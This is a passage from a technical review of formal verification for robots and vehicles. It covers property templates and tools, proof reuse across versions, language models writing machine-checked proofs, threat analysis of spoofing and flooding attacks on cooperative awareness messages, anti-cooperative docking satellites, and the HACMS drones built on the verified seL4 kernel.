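There are nine templates for requirements and eleven for formal assertions. The engineer's choice of template also determines which tool runs:

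| Kind of property | Example | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | After a request, the next different event is an image | FDR4 |
| Deadline | A gas-detecting robot records an obstacle's location within one time unit | FDR4 |
| General correctness | The planning component never gets stuck | FDR4 or Isabelle |
| Probability or average | A mail robot makes more than 8 moves on average before its battery is empty | PRISM |
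| Possible or inevitable outcomes | The mail robot has some path on which it never gets stuck | PRISM |

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. It can handle models with real numbers, which FDR4 cannot explore state by state.

The deadline template would fix SR1, but the engineer would have to choose the number of time units, which SR1 doesn't specify. Once the deadline arrives, the template's specification lets no more time pass until the response occurs. If the model allows another tick before the response, FDR4 finds a trace that the specification forbids.

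### Twelve requirements in four case studies

| Case | Requirements | Tool | Time for the new automatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing robot | 4 | FDR4 | 0.18 seconds |
| High-voltage controller for a painting robot | 4 | FDR4 | 0.36 seconds |
| Mail-delivery robot | 3 | PRISM | 0.10 seconds |
| Safety monitor for an underwater vehicle | 1 | Isabelle | 0.67 seconds |

The times cover generating the assertions and inserting the evidence, but not verification. For one of the mail robot's requirements, PRISM ran eight checks on a model with 643,972 states. Each check took about 42 seconds, for a total of more than five and a half minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a laptop-dismantling robot waiting for permission to try a new screw, but too long for many other robots.

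Yan and colleagues report successful checks of that requirement, of one about the painting robot's voltage setting, and of the underwater monitor, which a proof in Isabelle showed can never get stuck. They do not report whether the unscrewing robot's four checks passed. Where earlier researchers had written assertions for the same models by hand, the generated assertions always gave the same result.

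The painting robot's high voltage can ignite paint in the air, so the controller must set the voltage to zero whenever its power supply switches off. After the first such response, the printed specification of this requirement continues with a different requirement instead of returning to its own start. This may be a misprint, because the template returns to the start. If FDR4 checked the printed version, the result covers only the first power cut.

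The mail robot's requirements are weak for a different reason. The robot moves at random between eight offices and a charging station, starting with 20 units of charge and using one per move. PRISM confirmed that, for each office, the probability of running out of charge there is below 50%. A robot that always ran out of charge eventually, and was equally likely to do so in each office, would pass with a probability of 12.5% for each. Another requirement is met if there is any path, however unlikely, on which the robot never gets stuck. The third requires more than 8 moves on average, which looks impossible to fail if a full battery lasts for 20.

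Templates save less time at first than you would expect from the millisecond figures, because filling one in takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. Yan and colleagues estimate that writing an assertion by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case another 1 to 2, for a total of 4 to 12 minutes. The benefit comes with later versions. If the model changes but the requirements stay the same, the tools can repeat the checks and replace the evidence without retyping, and nobody can forget to update a claim.

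Engineers still do some of the work manually. When a check fails, they have to open FDR4 or PRISM to find out why, because the assurance case records only the failure. They also insert Isabelle's results by hand.

### Carrying a proof over to the next version

Developers don't always have to repeat a proof. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019), in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, use refinement to transfer guarantees from an old model to a new one. Let $\rho$ translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one. Suppose that for every step $s \rightarrow s'$ of the new model, $\rho(s) \rightarrow \rho(s')$ is a step that the old model allowed. If $\varphi$ is an invariant of the old model, then

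$$\varphi(\rho(s)) \rightarrow \varphi(\rho(s')).$$

So if $\varphi$ holds at the start, it holds throughout every run of the new model too.

For example, the unscrewing robot's old model might allow any torque up to 0.5 newton metres, with a proof that the robot never exceeds this limit. An update then adds a table with a torque for each type of screw. If every entry is at most 0.5, the old model already allowed every new step, and the guarantee still holds. If a new screw needs 0.6, the refinement check fails, and the developers have to justify a higher limit.

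The theorem covers only properties that must always hold. A new version of the software could omit the steps that finish the job and still pass, so showing that every screw eventually comes out would need a separate proof. Gleirscher and colleagues applied the method to a mobile ground robot, moving in two steps from a very abstract model to one with path planning and emergency braking.

### Rebuilding arguments and reopening claims

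PRISM2GSN, which Abeywickrama and colleagues built for the nuclear inspection robot, generates part of the argument as well as the evidence. Whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, the tool reruns PRISM and writes a new argument in a format that AdvoCATE can display. The argument's top goal is that the properties hold. Each property has its own goal below it, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.

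The tool refreshes the argument when the properties change, but an update to the robot would usually change the model, which is in another file. The engineer then has to save the properties again to trigger the refresh. The tool also takes each formula as given, so it would attach the verdict on the nuclear robot's mistaken formula about Caution mode to the argument like any other. A hazard that no property mentions doesn't appear in the generated argument.

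Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose ways to keep the case current while the robot works. One kind of monitor would check an assumption, such as one about sensor data, and reopen the goal that depends on it if the assumption fails. Another would track a confidence score for each goal and reopen the goal if the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, an analysis would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would use cost estimates to decide which evidence to regenerate first.

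Reopening a goal changes a document but doesn't by itself stop the robot, so the developer would also have to decide what the robot may do while the goal is open. For the unscrewing robot, the obvious choice is to lift the screwdriver and wait for a person.

Calinescu and colleagues went further with ENTRUST, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). It combines checks before deployment with checks during operation, and updates the assurance case when the software changes its own configuration. The researchers built two such systems and tested them with simulated changes. One is a currency-trading system that chooses between two versions of each of six services, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible configurations. Software can check that many options as it runs, but a robot that meets an unanticipated screw may need a change that nobody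 listed in advance. The evaluation also did not cover the validity or formalisation of the requirements.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Generate assertions from templates and replace FDR4 and PRISM evidence | Built |
| Rebuild a PRISM argument when the property file changes | Built (PRISM2GSN) |
| Check known configurations during operation and update the case | Built and tested with simulated changes (ENTRUST) |
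| Link FDR4 results to the nuclear robot's argument | Done by hand |
| Reopen a goal when a monitor detects a broken assumption | Proposed |
| Work out which evidence an update affects and regenerate only that | Proposed |
| Update the unscrewing robot's case before it applies an adaptation | Proposed |

### Language models that write proofs

Language models can now do much of the proving. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language of the debris arm's proofs, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. On an easier test, restoring missing hints in Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement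 Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the 96% combines the successes of all the models, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

Newer models do much better on harder material. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert days. Claude Opus 4.7, without internet access, proved them all in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. In under two hours, it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

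After each failed attempt, the model received the line where the proof broke, the error message and the statement still to prove, and it could try again up to 30 times. Other checks rejected any proof that skipped a step, added an axiom or altered the lemma. Nobody has to trust the model, because the proof assistant's small core program checks the finished proof.

AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs of research theorems, so a difficult proof is no longer a good reason to leave robot software unverified. Obvious targets include the simplified library functions in the debris arm's model and the indoor rover's requirement to visit every heat point, which might be provable for floors of any size. After an update, an AI system could repair the broken proofs overnight. Timing is another candidate, since a robot's controller has to finish its calculations before each deadline. *PROVE-RT*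 (2026) uses language models to write proofs about such deadlines, and notes that earlier efforts mostly concerned mathematics and general software.

For many robots, though, proof was never the largest part of the work. The models, contracts and surrounding argument for the indoor rover's battery took far more effort than the proof did. In the Iris experiment, experts had already written all the definitions and lemma statements over more than a decade. A robot developer usually starts without such definitions and statements.

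### Whether the specification is right

Language models can also draft specifications. Yan and colleagues describe the models' accuracy at translating requirements into temporal logic as limited, but want to explore using them with the templates. Some of the difficulty comes from vague requirements, since no translator could have derived the dressing robot's 30-second limit from the words "in a timely manner".

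A verifier may also accept a program without checking much about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 short programming problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification, though this does not measure how many specifications were right, because a statement written directly in the program can also be good.

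Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible cause, and an error in translation or in the tests is another. Their example of a weak specification is a program that should return the largest number in a list but has to satisfy only

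$$\mathit{result} \geq 0.$$

A program that always returns 0 passes. People make the same mistake, as the debris arm's requirement for candidate grips showed.

Language models can also review safety arguments, though a proof assistant cannot check their comments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives an example in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, reviewed a safety case for a drug infusion pump. Two goals in the case had the same label, G3. Only one lacked support, but the model reported both as faulty. A human reviewer would have to check each such comment against the diagram.

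A more mechanical safeguard is to test the specification itself. One such check turns the specification into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect results to see whether it accepts the correct ones and rejects the rest. Vempaty and colleagues' method produced 1,316 programs that were verified and passed their tests, but only 41% of them passed a set of checks that included this one.

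The same idea works for robots. An engineer could test SR1's specification on a trace in which the camera image never arrives, and see at once that the specification accepts it. But the engineer has to think of that trace first. For a requirement about screws, the engineer also has to know which ways of removing a screw are dangerous.

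## Messages between vehicles: threat analysis decides what to verify

Someone has to decide that a property matters before a verification specialist can prove it. Hazard analysis supplied the properties for the rover and the farm robot, but it mostly starts from faults, mistakes and bad luck. An attacker can cause a combination of events that would almost never happen by chance. Security specialists look for such combinations through threat analysis, which systematically lists and ranks who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. They usually write their findings in ordinary prose, which a model checker can't use.

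*Using Threat Analysis Techniques to Guide Formal Verification* (Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues, 2019) combines the work of security analysts and verification specialists to study the status messages that connected vehicles broadcast to one another. The researchers extended this work in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages* (2023).

Security properties worth proving are hard to find. Proving that a channel is encrypted could include proving the mathematics of the encryption itself, which is excessive for most applications, while proving that a program uses https instead of http is too trivial to be useful. Farrell and colleagues therefore looked for attacks that could break a safety property, such as the absence of collisions.

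### How the experts divide the work

Usually one team verifies the system and another analyses the threats to it. Either team may demand changes, which can invalidate the other's results, so the two may go back and forth for a long time before both are satisfied. In the combined procedure they work in parallel from one description of the system:

| Stage | Security specialists | Verification specialists |
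|---|---|---|
| Describe the system's use | Write the use cases | Build a formal model around those use cases |
| Say what could go wrong | Identify attackers, their aims and the threats | State the properties the system needs in order to work safely |
| Choose what to check | Estimate the risk of each threat | Turn the riskiest threats into formal properties, or add an attacker to the model |
| Check | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Prove the properties, find counterexamples or generate runtime monitors |
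| Revise | Propose countermeasures | Change the model and repeat the checks |

With the security specialists' ranking, the verification specialists don't have to guess which of many possible properties to spend weeks verifying. In return, they give the security specialists a model for testing whether a countermeasure works.

The procedure has no end point. Monitors keep running after the vehicles go into service, and attackers keep developing new methods, so the teams may have to return to any stage.

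### What the vehicles send

A cooperative awareness message contains the sender's position, speed and heading, and any vehicle within radio range can read it. If a car ahead brakes, the cars behind can slow down as soon as they receive its next message. Bauder (2023) notes in *Cooperative Awareness Messages* that Volkswagen was already selling cars in Europe that use these messages.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines the format and timing of these messages. Under ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), a vehicle must leave 100 to 1,000 milliseconds between messages. Within those limits, it sends a new message when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres a second. A car driving at 30 metres a second covers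 4 metres in 0.13 seconds. If it checks these conditions every 0.1 seconds, it sends a message at every other check, or about five a second.

Messages normally carry a digital signature and a certificate. The signature shows that the sender had the right private key, and the certificate lists what the sender is allowed to send, but neither shows that the contents are true.

### Attackers, aims and threats

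The team chose one use case, in which vehicles use the messages to predict a collision and slow down in time. They then listed possible attackers, from a lone outsider with few resources to a hostile state with advanced equipment, and described four *abuse cases*, which are things an attacker might want to achieve:

- cause a collision;
- clear traffic from the attacker's own route, for example by reporting congestion there;
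- steer a vehicle to a place where it is easier to steal;
- pose as an emergency vehicle to get priority.

To classify the threats, the team used STRIDE, a scheme that two Microsoft engineers introduced in 1999. Its name is made up of the initials of six categories:

| Category | Meaning for the vehicle messages |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker sends messages in another vehicle's name |
| Tampering | An attacker alters a message that another vehicle sent |
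| Repudiation | A vehicle denies sending a message that it did send |
| Information disclosure | A vehicle reads messages not intended for it |
| Denial of service | Vehicles don't send their messages within a reasonable time |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker sends messages without permission to do so |

STRIDE is still in use. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines it with a catalogue of known attack patterns, for the threat analysis that the car industry does under the ISO/SAE 21434 standard.

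The specialists then rated each threat's likelihood and its impact on safety as high, medium or low. A fixed grid combined the two ratings into a risk level. For example, high impact and medium likelihood gave a high risk, while medium impact and low likelihood gave a low one.

| Attacker's aim | Spoofing | Denial of service | Other threats rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a collision | High | High | Repudiation: low |
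| Clear a route | Low | Low | Elevation of privilege: low |
| Make theft easier | Medium | High | Repudiation: low |
| Get priority | Medium | Not rated | Information disclosure: high |

The team chose spoofing and denial of service for verification. Signatures and certificates already deal with most tampering, repudiation and elevation of privilege. Information disclosure also received a high rating, because an attacker could study a real emergency vehicle's messages to imitate them. The team left it out because the messages are meant for everyone. That is a sensible reason not to attempt a proof, but it does not reduce the risk.

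The ratings are expert judgements, since a new system has no record of attacks from which to calculate frequencies. Farrell and colleagues argue that a quick, rough rating is enough because it only decides what to verify first. This is convincing if the team works through the whole list. If time runs out first, an underrated threat gets no formal analysis, and the team cannot tell from the results that its rating was too low.

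### Where the team and ETSI differ

The team checked their threat analysis against one published by ETSI (2017). It lists nine threats to vehicles, and several match the team's. But the team excluded malware and radio jamming as out of scope. They also excluded attacks that replay old messages, because other parts of the standard protect against those. Excluding jamming is odd, since the team's own table of abuse cases names an external jammer as a way to cause a collision.

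One of the differences seems to come from the word "denial". ETSI lists "denial of transmission" as a form of repudiation, in which a sender denies having sent a message and no log exists to prove otherwise. Farrell and colleagues interpret it as a vehicle that sends messages too seldom, classify it as denial of service instead, and conclude that such classifications are subjective. ETSI also puts late and missing transmissions under denial of service. Because STRIDE has no formal definitions, two groups of experts can appear to disagree about a threat when they are discussing different ones.

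### Three vehicles in a line

To study spoofing, the team modelled three vehicles driving one behind another and checked the model with the model checker SPIN. Every three time steps, the leader picks a speed of 1, 3 or 5 at random and broadcasts it. One step later, the middle vehicle sets its speed to the average, rounded down, of the speeds last reported by the leader and the tail vehicle. One step after that, the tail vehicle copies the leader's speed and reports it to the middle vehicle. At the start, the middle vehicle has only the leader's message, so it drives at half the leader's speed.

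Let $v$ be the middle vehicle's distance behind the leader and $t$ the tail vehicle's. They start at $v=10$ and $t=25$. The vehicles never collide if

$$G(v>0)\ \wedge\ G(t>v).$$

SPIN confirmed this for every sequence of speeds the leader can choose. A short calculation shows why the tail vehicle doesn't hit the middle one. Suppose the leader changes its speed from $a$ to $b$. The tail vehicle last reported $a$, so the middle vehicle drives at $(a+b)/2$ for three steps, while the tail vehicle drives at $b$. Ignoring the short delays, the gap between them changes by

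$$3\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-b\right)=\frac{3}{2}(a-b).$$

The gap shrinks when the leader speeds up and recovers by the same amount when it slows down again. Over a long drive, the change in the gap therefore depends only on the leader's first and last speeds. Going from a standstill to a speed of 5 shrinks the gap by 7.5 units, half of the initial 15.

### The attacker's false speed

The team then added an attacker to the model. At any time after the vehicles are under way, the attacker may replace two messages to the middle vehicle, one from the leader and one from the tail vehicle. Each false message gives a speed of 1 or 5.

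SPIN now found a counterexample. The attacker tells the middle vehicle that the leader's speed is 1 when it is 5. The middle vehicle slows down, the tail vehicle keeps matching the leader, and the two collide.

Farrell and colleagues describe this trace in words and don't list the positions, but the published rules are simple enough to follow by hand. If the leader drives at a steady 5 from the start, the gap between the middle and tail vehicles settles at 11 units. One false message then reduces the middle vehicle's speed to $(1+5)/2=3$ for three steps. If the attacker also replaces the tail vehicle's message with a 1, the average falls to 1:

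| Steps after the middle vehicle slows down | Gap after one false message | Gap after two false messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 (collision) |

By this reckoning, the false message about the leader isn't enough on its own, and the attacker has to use both replacements. The summary mentions only one, so the model may handle timing slightly differently. Either way, the weakness is that the vehicles copy one another's speeds without checking the distance between them, so they don't recover the distance lost through a false message.

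A counterexample with one attacker is enough to show that a design is unsafe, but a proof of safety covers only the attackers in the model. The attacker in this model can't report a false position, make up a vehicle or send three false messages. The team knows of no systematic way to find every model that includes a spoofing attack, and suggests going through the message's fields one by one. Specialists in cryptographic protocols often assume a far more powerful attacker, who can read, block and replace any message but can't break the encryption. This assumption covers many attacks at once, but it is normally used to check secrecy and identity rather than where the vehicles end up.

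### Proving that messages go out on time

For denial of service, the team wrote the procedure that sends the messages in Dafny, the language of the debris arm's proofs. A Dafny programmer attaches several kinds of statement to the code:

- A *precondition* must be true when the procedure starts.
- A *postcondition* must be true when it finishes.
- A *loop invariant* must be true before a loop starts and after each round of it.

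The precondition and postcondition form a contract. Dafny turns the program and the contract into logical formulas, and an automatic prover tries to show that the postcondition follows whenever the precondition holds. If the program contains a loop, the invariant has to imply the postcondition when the loop ends.

Here the precondition requires a sensible minimum interval, between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. With the minimum at 100, the postcondition is that sending $k$ messages takes a time $T$, in milliseconds, with

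$$100k\leq T\leq1000k.$$

Ten messages must therefore take between 1 and 10 seconds. The same statement also serves as the invariant. Before the first message, $k$ and $T$ are both zero, so it holds. If it holds after $k$ messages, and the next one follows after an interval $d$ of between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, then

$$100(k+1)\leq T+d\leq1000(k+1),$$

so it also holds after $k+1$ messages.

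A limit on the total time would still allow nine messages in a burst followed by a long silence. The team therefore added a second postcondition, which requires every interval between consecutive messages to stay within the limits. Dafny also requires a proof that the program finishes, but a real vehicle keeps sending messages until somebody switches it off. The team therefore gave the procedure a maximum number of messages and proved the result for any such maximum.

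### What false sensor readings can change

An attacker who gets into a vehicle's computer could feed the procedure false readings. The first version of the proof assumed readings were within plausible ranges, such as a speed between 0 and 100. The team removed those assumptions, and Dafny still verified the program.

The program's structure explains this result. The program first waits for the minimum interval, whatever the sensors report. After that, it sends a message at once if the readings change enough, and otherwise sends one before the maximum interval ends. The readings can therefore affect the timing of a message only within these two limits.

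The proof covers only the timing of the messages. If the attacker sets the position to a point 200 metres away, the vehicle will broadcast that position on time and with a valid signature. The attacker can also make the readings jump constantly, which forces the vehicle to send ten messages a second and adds to the load on every vehicle nearby.

The attacker might instead alter the settings, for example by raising the minimum interval to an hour. The team wrote a second version of the procedure that resets any out-of-range setting to the nearest permitted value. This helps against an attacker who can edit a configuration file, but not against one who can replace the program.

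The proof also simplifies time. The Dafny program keeps the time in a variable and adds to it whenever it waits, whereas a vehicle's clock runs on its own and a busy processor may be late. ETSI requires a vehicle to generate each message in less than 50 milliseconds, and only measurements or a separate timing analysis can show that it does. The proof ends when the program adds the message to a list, so it doesn't cover a message that a jammer then blocks.

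### A braking rule that looks reversed

The team verified a second procedure, which decides whether a vehicle should brake in response to the messages it has received. The procedure uses a message more than a second old only if the vehicle's own sensors show that the sender is close. This rule is meant to help when an attacker delays messages or blocks new ones.

As printed, the procedure brakes if

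$$\text{time to stop}\times\text{safety factor}\leq\text{time to collision}.$$

With a safety factor of 1, a car that needs 4 seconds to stop would brake if the collision were 10 seconds away, but not if it were 2 seconds away. The comparison should surely be reversed. The function meant to calculate the time to collision also divides a distance by a time, which gives a speed.

These may be printing errors. Dafny could not have caught them, because the postcondition uses the same comparison and function as the code. A test with two cars on a collision course would have exposed them.

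### Too many messages to check

A vehicle can control how often it sends messages, but not how many it receives. With enough other vehicles nearby, any on-board computer will fall behind in checking signatures. The claim that a vehicle always processes its messages in time is therefore false in general and cannot be proved, so the team instead used runtime monitors on the logs of a traffic simulation.

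In the simulation, a car entered a single-lane road every 2.5 to 2.9 seconds, and every car sent ten messages a second. The team compared two kinds of signature. A car computer with a 792 MHz processor took 14 milliseconds to check the stronger kind, or about 71 checks a second, and 8 milliseconds to check the weaker kind, or 125 a second. The monitor reported a violation whenever a car had more unchecked messages in its queue than it could check in one second.

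| Time to check one signature | Queue limit | Violations with 2 cars | Violations with up to 50 cars | First violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ms | 71 | None | 94.7% of 286,337 events | 30.2 seconds, after 10 cars had entered |
| 8 ms | 125 | None | 67.3% of 290,343 events | 48.4 seconds, after 16 cars had entered |

With the stronger signature, a car can check 71 messages a second. Eight neighbours send 80, so the queue should start to grow once there are roughly nine cars on the road. With the weaker signature, it should take roughly 14 cars. When the queue is at its limit, a new message waits about a second to be checked, and in that time a car driving at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres.

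The simulation included no attacks. The cars overloaded one another by sending messages at the fastest rate the rules allowed, so the monitor detects overload whether or not an attack caused it. Each report identifies the message that pushed the queue over the limit and the car that sent it, but that car may have done nothing unusual.

If all 50 cars sent only one message a second, each would receive 49, which is within both limits. The standard lets vehicles send less often when the radio channel is crowded, but a receiver's processor may be overloaded before the channel is. Farrell and colleagues suggest that vehicles could check the most important messages first, such as those from the nearest cars.

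A stronger signature is harder to forge but takes longer to check, which makes it easier to overwhelm a vehicle by flooding it with messages. Flooding can also enable spoofing, because a vehicle that can't keep up may act on messages it hasn't checked.

The team generated another monitor from the no-collision property but did not attach it to a running system. This monitor would report a collision only after it had happened. In a French project, Bannour and Haddad used monitoring to check whether software that sends and receives the same messages follows ETSI's specification.

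### Checking the messages against the vehicle's own sensors

The counterexample suggested a countermeasure. The team assumed that each vehicle has a laser scanner or a similar sensor that measures the distance to the vehicle in front, and gave the middle and tail vehicles new rules:

- If the vehicle in front is less than 10 units away, stop.
- If it is more than 25 units away, drive at 5.
- Otherwise, follow the messages as before.

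SPIN found no collision under these rules, even with the same attacker. In the hand-worked example, the gap falls from 11 units to 9 after one step, and the tail vehicle stops.

Vehicles in this model stop instantly, however. A real car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, the figure in the team's Dafny code, would take almost 7 seconds and 100 metres to stop. The team also chose the thresholds by hand to suit the starting distances. The result supports the idea of checking distances, but an engineer would have to redo the analysis with realistic braking before relying on any particular threshold.

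To cause a collision by impersonating another vehicle, an attacker would now have to flood the target with more messages than it can check, blind or deceive its sensors, and send a false message. The team considers this unlikely, but one hostile car driving beside the target could carry the equipment for all three steps, so they are not independent obstacles. An attacker who controls a properly certified vehicle could skip the flooding, because false messages about that vehicle's own speed would have valid signatures.

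The countermeasure also works only within the sensors' field of view. Messages are most valuable when they warn of a car around a bend or behind a lorry, but in those cases the vehicle has no sensor data to check them against.

### A satellite that refuses to dock

*Security-Minded Verification of Space Systems* (Maple, Bradbury and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to two satellites that dock without human help. One, the chaser, brings supplies to the other, the target. Engineers already distinguish cooperative targets, which help with the docking, from non-cooperative ones, which do not. The paper added the *anti-cooperative* target, which an attacker controls and which works against the chaser.

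Such a target could keep rotating so that the chaser wastes fuel trying to line up with it, or move away and draw the chaser out of its orbit. The attacker might be an insider, a competitor or a hostile state that has installed malicious software on the target. The team wrote two security properties and two functional ones:

| Property in English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Don't use more than $x$ kg of fuel while trying to dock | $G(\mathit{fuelRemaining}\geq x)$ |
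| After docking or giving up, be within $y\%$ of the desired orbit | $G(\mathit{dock}\rightarrow X(\mathit{orbit}=\mathit{initialOrbit}\pm y\%))$ |
| The distance between the satellites always decreases | $G(\mathit{distance}\geq X\,\mathit{distance})$ |
| If the conditions are right, the satellites eventually dock | $G(\mathit{conditions}\rightarrow F\,\mathit{dock})$ |

Maple and colleagues reason that all four should hold if the target cooperates, but not if it is anti-cooperative. They didn't publish a detailed model or check the formulas with a tool. They propose that the chaser should recognise a misbehaving target and abort. The functional properties then need an extra assumption, so the last one becomes "if the conditions are right and the target cooperates, the satellites eventually dock".

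The first two formulas don't match their English versions, and the differences matter most during an attack. With 100 kg of fuel and $x=20$, the English sentence allows the chaser to use 20 kg, while the formula allows it to use 80. The second formula applies only after a successful docking, so if the target dodges until the chaser abandons the docking, the formula allows the chaser to end up in any orbit.

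Hostile behaviour is hard to recognise, because a target with a faulty thruster may move in the same way as one under an attacker's control. The chaser can stay within its fuel limit without telling the two apart, as long as its estimates of fuel use are right. Before each manoeuvre, it can check that it will still have enough fuel to retreat with its reserve intact, much as the indoor rover compares its battery level with the route to the charger. This check protects the fuel reserve, but an attacker can still prevent the docking.

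### Whether the combined procedure works better

The researchers expect joint security and verification work to shorten development and focus proofs on the properties that matter. Neither expectation has been tested. The studies report no working hours and have no comparison group of separate security and verification teams. A fair test would give joint and separate teams the same system with planted weaknesses, then record which weaknesses they found and how long they took.

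The vehicle study shows that the procedure can trace a threat listed in prose to a concrete collision, then test a countermeasure with a model checker. It is less clear that STRIDE was necessary, since a verification specialist who had never heard of it might also have asked what happens when a message is false.

The separate pieces of evidence also don't combine into a single result, because they come from different models. The SPIN model contains three vehicles but no realistic message timing. The Dafny program includes that timing for only one vehicle, and the traffic simulation is a third model. Farrell and colleagues rely on expert opinion to judge whether their models are consistent, as the indoor rover's team did.

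Other researchers are trying to automate the translation of threat analyses into properties to verify. *An Approach to Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Systems using Threat Analysis* (2026) uses language processing to extract security details from the text of a threat analysis and generate properties from them. It demonstrates the method on a high-level design for vehicles that communicate over 5G. This could save much of the translation work, but any threat missing from the text will also be missing from the properties. Specialists can check catalogues of attack patterns for threats they have forgotten, though these catalogues cover only previously recorded attacks.

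## The HACMS drones: verified software tested by professional hackers

The proofs about vehicle messages apply only to the program as its developers wrote it, so they no longer hold if an attacker takes over the vehicle's computer and replaces that program. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA research program that ran from 2012 to 2017, aimed to make such takeovers much harder. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. DARPA hired professional hackers to attack both aircraft before and after the rebuild.

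According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the researchers prepared for an attacker who can't touch the aircraft but has its complete design and source code. The program concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once, and it assumed that the hardware works correctly.

### An hour to break into a helicopter

The hackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles and their documentation and code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. The takeover proves little, because the quadcopter was a hobby model with an unencrypted radio link.

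The helicopter's designers had concentrated on safety, but the hackers broke into it within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). The hackers could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*).

### Rebuilding the software

The researchers rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control software, and critical parts of the helicopter's, in Ivory. This programming language rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, which attackers often exploit. For the first rebuilt quadcopter, with about 80,000 lines of such code, they proved three properties of the whole system:

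- The software never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for it.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- It eventually acts on every proper message that reaches the quadcopter.

The words "that reaches the quadcopter" matter, since no software can guarantee that a message gets past a jammer.

The team described both aircraft in AADL, the architecture language also used for the debris arm, and a tool called Resolute generated assurance cases from these descriptions. One claim was that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. Resolute splits this claim into one about the encryption and one about the path commands take through the software, then checks the path by following the connections in the architecture. If an engineer adds a connection that bypasses decryption, the second claim fails the next time Resolute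 runs.

### The seL4 kernel

All of this depends on the operating system, especially its kernel, the part with full control of the memory and processor. Anyone who takes over the kernel controls every program on the computer. Linux, which many robots use, has more than 40 million lines of code. The HACMS teams used seL4, a *microkernel* with about 10,000 lines of C. It does only the work that requires full control, while device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs.

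Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains why the small size was essential. The effort of verifying a program grows roughly with the square of the size $n$ of its specification. Splitting the program into $k$ independent parts of equal size would reduce the effort from $n^2$ to

$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{k}.$$

The functions of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, so its designers couldn't split it into ten separate parts, which would have taken a tenth of the work. Instead, they had to keep the whole kernel small.

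The central proof, finished in 2009, is a refinement proof like the one for the nuclear robot's controller. It shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the verified code, but a specification could still allow one program to overwrite another's memory, so the researchers also proved that seL4 keeps programs apart. To use anything outside itself, a program needs a *capability*, a token held by the kernel that identifies one object and lists what the program may do with it. In a correctly configured system, no program can gain more authority than its developers planned, change data without permission or read another program's data through the channels that the proof covers. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

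Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years. The first proof took eleven, and the team spent another nine on the tools for it. That proof had about 200,000 lines, and according to Heiser, the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million. Klein and colleagues count 18 person-years for all the proofs specific to seL4 by 2018, or 20 with design and coding. A similar microkernel without proofs took six, so verification multiplied the effort by about 3.3. Each new system can reuse the proofs, and the researchers estimate that the extra proof work for a suitable one takes weeks rather than years.

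### Why a hacked camera need not matter

Each aircraft has a flight computer, which keeps it stable and controls the motors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided the software above it into separate components. The camera software runs on an ordinary copy of Linux inside one of them.

The table shows what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the quadcopter's mission computer:

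| Part | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Linux, with the camera and Wi-Fi | Destroy the camera software; send false data to other components |
| Radio link | Block or alter encrypted messages, but not forge a valid command |
| Encryption component | Send any command to the flight computer |
| seL4 | Anything |

Only the encryption component can pass commands to the flight computer's driver, so a hacked camera program cannot control the motors, whatever code the attacker runs. The developers have to verify or test the encryption component carefully, but they don't have to know anything about the millions of lines of Linux running beside it.

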